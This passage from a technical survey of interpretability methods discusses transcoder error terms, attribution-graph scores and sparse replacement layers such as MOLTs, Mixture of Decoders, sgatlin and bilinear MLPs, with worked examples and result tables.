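Attribution graphs don't have this problem, because their error nodes restore the correct activations at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an explanation ends at an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the same scores for a cross-layer transcoder that divides a fixed number of active latents among the layers.

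For each node, the completeness score takes the share of direct incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score measures the share of influence that, traced all the way back from the output, reaches the prompt tokens without ending at an error node.

| Transcoders | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
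|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | one example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | the same example | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, cross-layer | average of 100 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, per-layer | average of 100 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is much lower because a path has several steps, and each step can lead to an error node. If every node gets a share c of its influence from ordinary nodes, then about cⁿ of the influence is still on paths without error nodes after n steps back. With c = 0.9, that is 59 percent after five steps.

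This may explain why cross-layer transcoders did so much better in Ameisen and colleagues' example, although completeness was nearly equal. On another prompt, they found an average path length of 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. With these lengths, the rule gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Most of the advantage would then come from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step. The short paths are a flaw if the model itself computes in more steps than the graph shows.

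Both scores are limited as measures of what is missing because they usually treat negative influence as positive, so two error nodes that cancel each other count as two large influences. They also don't measure readability because, as Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, a graph of all the original neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0.

Averages can also hide prompts on which the explanation fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the input to the refusal latents. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Safety researchers would most want an explanation of the model's behavior on unusual prompts like this one.

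### How the error should have changed

Error nodes are constants. If someone changes an earlier latent, the real MLP recomputes its output, but the error term stays the same. The replacement model therefore omits any part of the resulting change that the transcoder doesn't capture.

Ameisen and colleagues compared such responses in the original model and in the replacement with its error terms added. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The responses differed more in later layers, especially in size, and the researchers suspect that the fixed normalization factors caused the difference in size.

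Larger transcoders did no better on this test and may have done slightly worse, even though their reconstruction error was lower. Missing features alone don't easily explain this, because adding those features should improve the responses too. Lookup tables in the larger transcoders could again be the reason, but the test doesn't show which computations the transcoders get wrong.

### Do interactions explain the error?

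Two 2026 studies took a more direct approach with sparse autoencoders, adding products of latents to the dictionary and checking whether the error shrank.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but let the decoder add vectors for pairs and triples of active latents. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the sum of "star" and "coffee". To avoid a separate vector for every pair, they let all interactions share a small number of directions, typically 64. Across four language models, simple classifiers that predict concepts from the latents improved by about 8 percent in F1 on average, but reconstruction error stayed about the same.

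If products of latents made up a large part of the error, one would expect including them to reduce it. This is some evidence that they don't make up a large part, at least for products simple enough to fit in 64 directions. But autoencoders are a poor test for missing products, because earlier layers have already computed any products an activation vector contains. Each product can have its own direction, so an autoencoder can give "Starbucks" its own latent. A transcoder, like the MLP it replaces, has to compute the product from its input.

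Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, a paper at the AAAI conference, makes a stronger claim. It proposes that networks store both which features are present and how they combine, and that autoencoders miss the second kind of information. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, and then a second model to predict the error from the latents z_i. The second model has a linear part and a part built from products of pairs:

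Σ v_i v_j z_i z_j, summed over all pairs i < j

Here v_i is a learned number for latent i, and the model computes 300 such sums with different numbers.

This correction reduced the error by 23.4 percent, but 95.5 percent of the correction came from the linear part and only 4.5 percent from the products. The linear part is also less informative than it seems, because the autoencoder's decoder is already a linear map of the latents, and adding a second one only gives another linear decoder. The second map can help if the first decoder doesn't suit the latents it receives. That seems plausible here, because Claflin trained the autoencoder with 1,024 active latents but used only the top 250 in this comparison.

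Claflin then trained all the parts together, which lowered the error from 0.275 for an autoencoder alone to 0.162, a 41.3 percent reduction. But the autoencoder from the first stage had an error of 0.136. If these figures are on the same scale, the full model did worse than a well-trained autoencoder without any interactions.

The effect on predictions is the most useful evidence for the claim:

| Parts added to the autoencoder | Reduction in KL divergence |
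|---|---|
| Products only | 8.6% |
| Linear part only | 50.9% |
| Both | 51.9% |

Claflin stresses that the products alone achieved about a sixth of the full improvement with 3 percent of the parameters. But once the linear part was included, the products added one percentage point, so a linear map could also supply most of what they contributed.

Finally, Claflin looked for a unit that makes two properties of a text, formality and emotion, interact. Changing the chosen unit affected the scores of formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). A p-value of this size is weak evidence because Claflin had picked the unit out of 7,500 for reacting strongly to the same kinds of text. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could produce an interaction in the word scores even if the unit did not.

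So Claflin's results are consistent with interactions contributing a little to the error, but they don't support the idea that interactions make up most of it. Like the results in *PolySAE*, they provide little evidence about transcoders.

### Does the error affect predictions?

A sceptic could argue that the error's contents hardly matter, because much of the error has little effect on the model's output. This is supported by the neuron-pruning experiment on Gemma 3 4B, where a replacement had a larger FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence.

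For autoencoders, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, and the linear part perhaps slightly more.

Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether these errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Claflin similarly found that they caused about three times the KL divergence of a random change. But a random change is a poor comparison because it mostly misses the directions to which the model is sensitive. Later experiments instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. The autoencoder errors did not stand out against these changes, so they seem to be about as harmful as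 other realistic changes of the same size.

No one has compared the parts of a transcoder's error as carefully. FVU probably overstates the problem on ordinary text, as the sceptic says. But the transcoders' low agreement with the 18-layer model shows that their errors change predictions once they accumulate. An error with little effect on average can also be decisive on a prompt like the scrambled request.

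### An experiment with known products and conjunctions

Finding out where products and conjunctions end up would require a layer deliberately built to contain them. Even in artificial settings, a small reconstruction error does not show that the learned directions are correct. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders on a model whose true output directions are known. The error was only 1 percent, but the average cosine between the learned and true directions was 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees. Shi and colleagues describe a worse case, in which autoencoders explained about 67 percent of the variance in data built from 3,200 known directions but closely matched only three of them.

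A suitable layer would receive about a thousand sparse features in superposition. It would copy some of them, compute a few hundred ANDs and a few hundred graded products, and add a dense sum of many small terms. The ANDs and products should range from common to very rare. One would then train transcoders of several widths and L0 values on this layer and test each computation separately.

For a pair of features x and y, the test could use the score that Nanda and colleagues applied to athletes' names. This score, C, is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither, here measured along the direction where the layer writes the result. The error's score is the layer's score minus the transcoder's:

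| What happened | C of the layer | C of the transcoder | C of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcoder computes the AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It misses the AND or replaces it with a sum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It computes the AND too weakly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It invents an AND | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| It misses a single feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One could test whether a transcoder represents a product as an AND by using half-strength inputs, for which C is 0.25 with a true product and zero with the usual AND latent.

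If the missed interactions disappear as width grows, the cause is ordinary missing latents. If they disappear only with a higher L0, the cause is the limit on active latents. If they persist in both cases, the single nonlinearity or the training method is a more likely cause. To test whether they matter, one could add a later layer that uses only some of the products, restore each missing interaction in turn, and measure how far the KL divergence falls.

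We could also use the same layer to check how far to trust tests that need no ground truth. We could predict its error linearly, once from the input and once from the output, as Engels and colleagues did for autoencoders, and check which computations end up in the part of the error that each prediction misses.

In a real model, one would first have to find features that interact. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) offers a possible method. (A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once.) The method treats each MLP neuron's activation as a function of the strengths of the features that feed it, and separates the contributions of single features from those of pairs. Another option is to use names, since Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan supply the four combinations without a dictionary. A transcoder that represents both athletes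 should reproduce the MLP's score on these names. If it doesn't, the difference is a missing conjunction in the error term.

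## Replacement layers made of sparse linear maps

With few active latents, a transcoder can apply only a low-rank map to a token, and a skip path applies the same matrix to every token. Several researchers have therefore tried a combination of the two, in which the layer still switches on only a few units per token, but each unit is a whole linear map instead of a single output direction:

contribution of unit t = g_t(x) × M_t x

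Here g_t(x) is the gate, a number that is zero on most tokens, and M_t is a fixed matrix. An attention head has a similar form because it applies a fixed linear map to information from another token, with a strength that depends on the input.

If a layer applies one linear map of rank 100 to English text and another to French, a skip transcoder may need 100 active latents on French tokens. Two gated linear maps can represent the same layer with one active at a time, if each gate is either on or off.

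Gates with graded strengths also allow multiplication. If two features have strengths x and y between 0 and 1, a unit with the gate ReLU(x) and a rank-1 map that reads y outputs exactly xy, whereas ReLU latents needed up to six active units to come within 0.01. A single unit can also approximate a SwiGLU neuron. If the neuron's readings are g and u, the unit ReLU(g) × u differs from the neuron's activation by at most 0.28 times the size of u.

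A ReLU layer applies a different linear map in each region of its input space, and the number of regions can be enormous, so it isn't obvious that a modest number of maps should be enough to approximate a real MLP. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) reports that sparse mixtures of experts (small subnetworks, of which a router selects a few per token) approximate the MLPs of pretrained models well on the activations those models produce, but not on random Gaussian inputs. The approximation therefore depends on some structure in the activations. A mixture fitted to ordinary activations could fail on unusual ones, including those experimenters create by strengthening or removing a feature.

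### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

The sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, comes from a preliminary note that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. It replaces an MLP with

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x, summed over the transforms t

The vector e_t and the number b_t determine when transform t is active, as the encoder vector and bias do for a transcoder latent. The function φ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The matrix V_t reduces x to r numbers, and U_t turns these into an output vector, so the transform has rank at most r. For a residual stream with 2,560 entries, a rank-32 transform has about 164,000 weights, while a full matrix has about 6.6 million.

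Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, which gives each rank the same share of the weights. Such mixtures did better than single-rank transforms with the same total number of parameters, although the researchers had not fully explored the options. Each unit of rank needs one input vector and one output vector, like a transcoder latent, so one group of 31 transforms has about as many weights as 2,576 latents.

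As with a transcoder, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty adds up

φ(e_t · x − b_t) × ‖U_t V_t‖

where ‖U_t V_t‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Without this second factor, training could make every gate a hundred times weaker and every matrix a hundred times larger, which would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged.

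The penalty favors one high-rank transform over many separate latents. A matrix with 512 singular values of 1 has a norm of √512, or about 23, so it adds about 23 to the penalty when its gate has strength 1. By contrast, 512 separate latents with activations and decoder vectors of length 1 would add 512. Merging transforms also lowers the penalty. Two rank-256 maps of this kind that are always active together add 32 in total, but a single rank-512 map that computes both adds only about 23. Training might therefore put unrelated operations into one transform because they tend to occur on the same tokens, though this seems to be untested in trained MOLTs. Training a cross-layer transcoder similarly favors letting one latent write to several layers.

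### Addition as ten rotations

Lindsey and colleagues motivate MOLTs with the tables of single sums they found in transcoders. A MOLT can represent addition much more compactly if the model places the ten digits around a circle. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) showed that a small transformer trained on modular addition works this way, converting the sum into a rotation. The example is also relevant to language models, because there is evidence that Llama uses circles at several periods.

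Let θ again be 36 degrees, so that the digit a has the position (cos θa, sin θa). The circle formula multiplies readings of the two positions, but for any fixed b, adding b turns every position by the same angle, and a rotation is a linear map:

R_b (p, q) = (p cos θb − q sin θb, p sin θb + q cos θb)

So ten transforms of rank 2 are enough, one for each value of b. The gate for the digit k can read b's position and compute

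ReLU(cos θ(b − k) − 0.9)

The gate's strength is 0.1 when b = k. For any other digit the cosine is at most 0.81, so the gate stays at zero. The transform's matrix is 10 times R_k to compensate for the factor of 0.1.

For 6 + 9, only the gate for 9 is active. Its rotation is 324 degrees (cosine 0.81, sine −0.59), the same whatever the first number is. It moves the position of 6, (−0.81, −0.59), to (−1, 0), the position of 5.

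| | Lookup table | Circle formula with ReLU hinges | Gated rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 latents | 24 latents | 10 transforms of rank 2 |
| Active for 6 + 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Weights, for a residual stream with d entries | 200d | 48d | 50d |
| Largest error on the ten digits | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The rotations need about as many weights as the circle formula did with ReLU latents, but they are exact and only one is active for each sum. They also generalize, because a linear map of a plane is fixed once we know what it does to two positions that don't lie on the same line through the centre. The transform for 8 can therefore be learned from sums like 2 + 8 and 3 + 8, and will then give the right answer for 7 + 8 even if that sum wasn't in the training data. For two numbers between 0 and 99, a table needs 10,000 rows, but 100 gated maps would be enough if each rotated the positions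 on all the circles at once.

The construction treats the two digits differently, so it still isn't the circle formula. When a moves slightly around its circle, the answer moves by the same angle. When b moves slightly away from 9, the answer doesn't turn, because b only affects the gate, which is at the peak of a cosine. The Jacobian is therefore right for a but wrong for b, whereas the lookup table's was wrong for both.

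The penalty also doesn't guarantee that training will find rotations. The active rotation adds 1.41 to the penalty, while a table latent that writes the same answer adds 1, so a MOLT with more transforms than it needs might still memorize sums. A MOLT is better protected against tables by having far fewer gates than a transcoder has latents.

### How MOLTs compare with transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of replacement on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, matching their parameter counts and varying the compute. For each fourfold increase in compute, they doubled both the parameters and the training steps. The largest transcoders, with about 10 million latents, had 32 times the parameters of the smallest and used 1,024 times the compute.

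At a given L0, the MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than the transcoders. Even the smallest MOLTs had lower error than the transcoders that used 1,024 times as much compute. If the smallest MOLTs used the same mix of ranks, the parameter count above implies that they had roughly 3,800 transforms. The transcoders' error appeared to level off at the largest sizes, while the MOLTs' did not, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could explain this.

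A large part of this advantage arises because L0 counts each active transform once, regardless of its rank. A transform of rank 512 reads along 512 input directions and can write along 512 output directions. The average rank in the mixture is about 83, so 50 active transforms would typically contain more than 4,000 pairs of input and output vectors, compared with 50 in a transcoder with the same L0. The average rank of active transforms is probably higher than 83, because Lindsey and colleagues found that high-rank transforms are active more often.

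The note doesn't compare MOLTs and transcoders at equal active rank, so it doesn't show how much of the MOLTs' gain comes from grouping directions under one gate and how much comes from using more directions. But the extra active directions, which L0 doesn't count, can't be the MOLTs' only practical advantage. The small MOLTs outperformed the largest transcoders with a thirty-second of the stored parameters, so they also got more accuracy from each weight.

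MOLTs also match the original layer's response to small input changes better than transcoders do. In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, MOLT Jacobians had a substantially higher cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian than transcoder Jacobians did at the same L0. The similarity stayed fairly stable as MOLTs grew, but seemed to fall as transcoders grew.

The rank limit would predict a difference in this direction. One can write the Jacobian of an active transform, with activation g_t and a ReLU gate, as

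U_t (g_t V_t + (V_t x) e_tᵀ)

The second term appears because changing x also changes the gate. Both terms begin with U_t, so their sum has rank at most r, and 50 transforms of rank 32 can reach a total rank of 1,600. With 1,000 equal singular values, 50 latents could reach a cosine of at most 0.22, but rank would not limit the cosine for these 50 transforms.

Higher rank doesn't guarantee a good match, since a random full-rank matrix would match badly. A closer match isn't always desirable either. If the small singular values of the MLP's Jacobian are mostly interference, as Olah expects, a MOLT could copy them too, and doing so would raise its cosine.

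### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues developed a closely related layer at about the same time, the Mixture of Decoders or MxD. Lindsey and colleagues learned of it when they published their own note. The two designs differ in how they keep the number of weights down. An MxD computes

MxD(x) = Σ a_n W_nᵀ z, with z = σ(Eᵀx)

The sum is over N maps, and TopK sets all but K of the gates a_n to zero. The maps act on a vector z of hidden units, which has the same length and nonlinearity as the original MLP's hidden layer.

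Separate matrices W_n would be far too expensive. For Llama 3.2 3B, Oldfield and colleagues use about 86,000 maps from 8,192 hidden units to 3,072 outputs, which would take 2.16 trillion weights for one layer. Instead, all the maps share a single matrix D, and each has only a vector c_n of its own:

W_n = D diag(c_n)

The vector c_n rescales the entries of the output one by one. Because D is shared, the layer can add up the scaling vectors before applying them:

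MxD(x) = (Σ a_n c_n) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose Dᵀz is (3, −2), and two maps are active with gates 0.5 and 0.25 and scaling vectors (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The scaling vectors add up to (1, 0.5), so the output is (3, −1). The whole layer for Llama 3.2 3B has 604 million weights, as many as a transcoder with 98,304 latents.

A short lemma shows that this sharing doesn't reduce the rank. If no entry of c_n is zero, diag(c_n) is invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. Every map then has the same rank as D, which can have full rank. In the trained layers, the average rank was 99 percent of the maximum.

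Oldfield and colleagues think the rank of the maps matters for accuracy. They compared MxDs with an older kind of mixture whose rank they could lower while keeping 32 maps active and the number of parameters the same. The model's loss rose notably as the rank fell, but stayed far below the loss with transcoders. This result may not carry over to MOLTs, because all the maps in the older mixture share one set of output directions, so lowering the rank confines the whole layer to a small space. Each MOLT transform has its own directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank makes a transform's role narrower and easier to interpret, and they say more work is needed to compare the designs. No direct comparison appears to have been published.

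### What the MxD experiments found

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers for GPT-2, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 480 million tokens of web text for each. They matched the parameter counts of MxDs and transcoders (skip transcoders had slightly more). MxDs beat both kinds of transcoder at every level of sparsity, and when very few units were active, their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'.

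The difference also showed in the text the models wrote. Given the first four words of each of 512 web passages, GPT-2 and Pythia 410M generated 32 more tokens, with and without a replacement layer. Continuations with an MxD matched the original model's for much longer.

For Llama, whose MLPs are gated, the hidden vector z has gated units as well:

z = ψ(E_gateᵀ x) ∗ (Eᵀx)

This requires no other change to the design, and the replacement then multiplies readings of the input the same way as the layer it imitates.

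Oldfield and colleagues checked whether the units specialize by testing how well a single unit predicts a known property of a text. They used 24 properties of whole passages, such as news topic, programming language or a person's profession, and ten properties of people that a classifier had to predict from their surnames. With 32 active units, MxDs did about as well as transcoders. None of the trained layers had a unit that predicted compound words, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski later found bigram latents in other transcoders.

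They also strengthened 100 units one at a time while the model continued the prompt "Let's talk about". Two language models judged whether each unit's ten continuations shared a theme and whether they were fluent. MxDs again scored about as well as transcoders.

The single-unit tests use only the gates, so they show when a map is active but not what it does. The steering test involves the maps, but a theme in the output describes a matrix with 8,192 rows only very roughly.

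The hidden vector z isn't sparse, which is a more basic problem. An MxD can use the original MLP's encoder as E and its decoder as D, with a single map active on every token. If that map's gate and every entry of its scaling vector are 1, the MxD reproduces the original MLP exactly but explains nothing about it. A low error at small K is therefore weak evidence that an MxD has broken the layer into readable parts.

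The trained MxDs are not just copies of this kind, although one map becomes shared across tokens. Oldfield and colleagues could prevent this sharing with only a small loss of accuracy, which suggests that the specialized maps can perform much of the layer's computation. But every map receives its input from the same few thousand dense units, so tracing how a property of x reaches the output requires following it through all of those units. A MOLT has no such hidden layer, because its transforms read the residual stream directly.

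### Sparse linear neurons from the start

MOLTs and MxDs both imitate the MLP of a finished model. (Barez and colleagues list MOLTs among methods that are interpretable by design, but the model they explain was not designed that way.) Schug instead trains language models that never had an ordinary MLP. In the sparsely gated linear neuron layer, or sgatlin, each unit is as small as possible:

output = Σ g_i w_out,i (w_in,i · x), summed over the selected neurons

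Each neuron computes one number from the input and writes it along one direction, so it is a rank-1 map. In each channel, a router selects eight neurons from a very large pool, and the layer sums the outputs of several parallel channels.

To choose among so many neurons with little compute, the router produces two short lists of scores and assigns each neuron its own pair of scores, one from each list. Two lists of 1,000 scores can then cover a million neurons. In Schug's largest models, less than 0.1 percent of the layer's parameters are active on a token.

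The neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, and adding one made the models worse. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 with ReLU, GELU or Swish. The selection itself is nonlinear, which seems to be enough. While the selection stays the same, the gate g_i is also a linear function of the input, so each selected neuron multiplies two linear functions, much like a hidden unit in a bilinear layer.

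When Schug trained every design with the same amount of compute, sgatlin models reached perplexity competitive with that of models using ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture of experts. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, but the compute budgets were small by current standards. Schug cautions that equal compute doesn't mean equal training time, because today's hardware is built for dense calculations.

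At most eight rank-1 maps are active in each channel, so an sgatlin layer has a rank limit much like a transcoder's. The limit matters less here because the sparse layer doesn't have to match a dense one. The rest of the model learns to work with the sparse layer, and there is no error term.

To interpret the four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug treated the set of gates on a token as a label for what the layer does there. Similar gates belonged to similar contexts. In a sentence about a dog named Max, the gates on "Max" were close to those on other names, and the gates on "dog" to those on other animal words. But the nearest matches for "wore" were distant and had no apparent connection.

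The experiment on facts paired nouns with adjectives, as in "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on one noun with the gates it had computed for another, which changes the maps but not the data they receive, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The effects were moderate. Swapping the gates at the noun had a larger effect than swapping them at the last word before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reads the noun. Swapping the gates in all layers had a much larger effect than swapping them in any single layer.

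A developer would have to adopt the layer before training to get this kind of transparency, so the method does not help with existing models.

### Are sparse maps readable?

The three tests for an analyzable layer give a different result for each design.

| | MOLT | MxD | sgatlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few active units | few gates, but each controls a map of rank 32 to 512 | 32 maps in the main tests, plus 3,072 to 8,192 dense hidden units | eight rank-1 neurons per channel |
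| Describable conditions | gates look about as clear as transcoder latents | single gates predict known properties about as well as transcoder latents | similar sets of gates occur in similar contexts |
| Fixed connections | yes, once the gates are known | no, they change with the hidden units | yes, once the gates are known |

The evidence on MOLT gates is informal. Lindsey and colleagues found that the texts on which transforms are active are qualitatively similar to those for transcoder latents. One high-rank transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. But we can know that a map is active on Spanish text without knowing what it does to the text, which is harder to work out.

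Unlike a transcoder latent, a transform has an output direction that depends on its input. Lindsey and colleagues therefore combine transforms with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream before and after the MLP, and intend people to study the two together. The transforms then show how one representation turns into the next.

If an earlier autoencoder latent i has activation z_i and decoder vector d_i, and a later latent j has encoder vector e_j, the contribution of i to j through transform t is

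z_i × g_t × (e_j · U_t V_t d_i)

The bracket is fixed, but there is now a second factor that changes with the input. The researchers first tried to interpret transforms by listing the pairs of latents with the largest brackets. The lists made little sense, presumably because of the same interference that affects direct links between transcoder latents.

### Transforms in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues had more success with individual prompts. In their attribution graphs, the nodes are autoencoder latents, and each edge is labelled with the transforms that contributed to it. In the addition example, the graph would have an edge from "6" to "5", labelled with the transform for adding 9. This describes the computation well, though it shows one of the two numbers being added as a node and the other only as a label.

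Some of the transforms in real graphs performed interpretable computations, but others were puzzling. Many edges ran through transforms active on key words such as "is" or "Assistant". Perhaps these transforms have a high rank and do many different things on such tokens. If so, the label describes only where the computation happens, not what it is.

Other transforms seemed redundant. In one graph, a latent for France fed into a latent for Paris through a transform that was also active on France, so the transform's label added no information beyond the France latent's own label.

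The France example also shows how such an edge can mislead. If the graph treats the gate as a constant, halving the France latent halves its contribution to Paris. But the France latent probably also helps activate the gate. If it were the gate's only input and the threshold were zero, halving it would also halve the gate, and the contribution would fall to a quarter. Analysts accept a similar simplification when they hold attention patterns fixed. In an MLP, however, the gate contains the nonlinearity, so explaining why it opened is a large part of explaining the layer.

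These graphs are also larger. With 50 active latents on each side of a layer and 50 active transforms, there are 125,000 possible contributions on one token instead of 2,500. The autoencoders also bring back error terms because they don't reconstruct the residual stream perfectly.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transforms might help to explain those errors. The MLP's input is roughly a sum of latents, and the MOLT applies a sum of maps to it, so the MLP's output is approximately

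Σ g_t z_i U_t V_t d_i, summed over all active transforms t and latents i

Each term corresponds to one latent and one transform. A concept too rare to have its own latent in the next layer's autoencoder may result from applying a common transform to a common latent, and an analyst could then describe it by naming the two. With 10,000 latents and 1,000 transforms, there are 10 million such descriptions. In a graph, an edge could then pass through several transforms in consecutive layers without stopping at an error node.

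The researchers had not tried this when they published the note. It would only work for errors that come from the MLP, and only if a few of the thousands of pairs on each token accounted for most of the error. It also assumes that people can say what the individual transforms do, but the "is" and "Assistant" transforms suggest that they often can't yet.

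## Bilinear layers and deeper encoders

Gated linear maps can represent products because the gate and the map both act on the input. In a bilinear layer, single hidden units can represent products. The layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity, so every output is a quadratic function of the input, which standard linear algebra can decompose. Another way to make a transcoder more expressive is to keep its latents the same but give the encoder more steps to compute which should be active.

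### Every output is a quadratic form

A bilinear layer computes

y = P[(Wx) ∗ (Vx)]

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hidden unit a takes the readings w_a · x and v_a · x (from row a of W and of V), multiplies them, and writes the product along p_a, column a of P. Suppose we want to understand the output along one direction u, such as the direction that makes a certain token more likely. It is

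u · y = Σ c_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀMx

with c_a = u · p_a and M = Σ c_a w_a v_aᵀ. Since xᵀMx is a single number, transposing it changes nothing, and xᵀMx equals xᵀMᵀx. We can therefore replace M with the symmetric matrix Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors q_i at right angles to one another, which gives

u · y = xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (q_i · x)²

Each term depends on a single reading of the input, and nothing in the formula requires running the model on any text.

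The product of two features is the simplest case. Let the input be just their two strengths, x = (x_1, x_2), and let one hidden unit have w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then M has a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and Q has ½ in both off-diagonal positions. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives ½ (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives −½ (1, −1). So the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the sum becomes

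½ ((x_1 + x_2)/√2)² − ½ ((x_1 − x_2)/√2)² = x_1 x_2

These are the two squares that ReLU latents could only approximate. A bilinear layer computes them exactly with one unit.

If we have dictionaries for the layer's input and output, we can also write Q in terms of latents. Input latents i and k, with activations z_i and z_k, contribute z_i z_k times a fixed number to an output latent's input. The connections are therefore the same for every input, as they are between transcoder latents, but each belongs to a pair of input latents. With 50 active input latents, each output latent receives 1,275 such terms, counting each latent paired with itself.

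### Experiments with bilinear models

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained models with bilinear layers and examined their eigenvectors. One task came from a public challenge to work out how a small network labels images of handwritten digits. The hidden rule, which was already known, was to answer "true" if an image resembled either one particular 1 or that image with black and white exchanged. Earlier solvers had needed the training images, a hint and several methods. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity on its own. But this rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives a large value for both a pattern and its opposite. Pearce and colleagues also had to train their own network, since their method doesn't work on the original one.

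In ordinary digit classification, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors hardly changed accuracy. The top eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits and were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. When Pearce and colleagues trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, so overfitting was visible from the weights alone.

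For language, the paper uses a six-layer transformer trained on short children's stories, with sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. It describes one hand-picked output latent that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word. Input latents for negation and for negative sentiment interact strongly in its matrix Q, but neither kind has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as expected for a product. The two eigenvectors together predicted the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

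In this model and two larger ones trained on web text, most output latents had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximation on tokens where they were active. This is a good result for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 percent of the variance in those activations unexplained. The correlation also depends on the dictionary. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Because the output directions come from a trained autoencoder, the analysis still depends partly on data.

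### The price in performance

Replacing the gated MLPs of a language model with bilinear layers seems to cost little, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues trained models of about 30 million parameters on the same stories:

| | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

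The SwiGLU model needed 6 percent fewer epochs to reach the bilinear model's loss. The bilinear layer takes less compute, so the difference disappeared at equal training time.

A developer could also convert an existing model. The nonlinearity in SwiGLU is g / (1 + e^(−βg)) with β = 1. Lowering β to zero turns it into g/2, so the gated neuron becomes the product gu/2. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowering β over 120 million tokens of training and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that received the same extra training with its gates intact, or roughly 5 percent higher perplexity. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that removing the nonlinearity all at once led to the same loss as removing it gradually.

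However, the extra training changed the converted model's weights, and the model may reach its predictions by steps that the original TinyLlama doesn't use.

### Fitting a quadratic to an existing layer

Explaining a model without altering it requires fitting the quadratic to the original layer. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the least-squares fit, for both gated and ungated MLPs, assuming that the layer's inputs are Gaussian. Each neuron's pre-activation is then Gaussian too, and the averages needed for the fit reduce to one-dimensional integrals.

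They tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. The quadratic explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial digits drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. The exact formula required too much computation for this mixture, so they started from a simpler fit and trained it further.

A score this high is less surprising than it seems. If t is a Gaussian reading with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(t) is about

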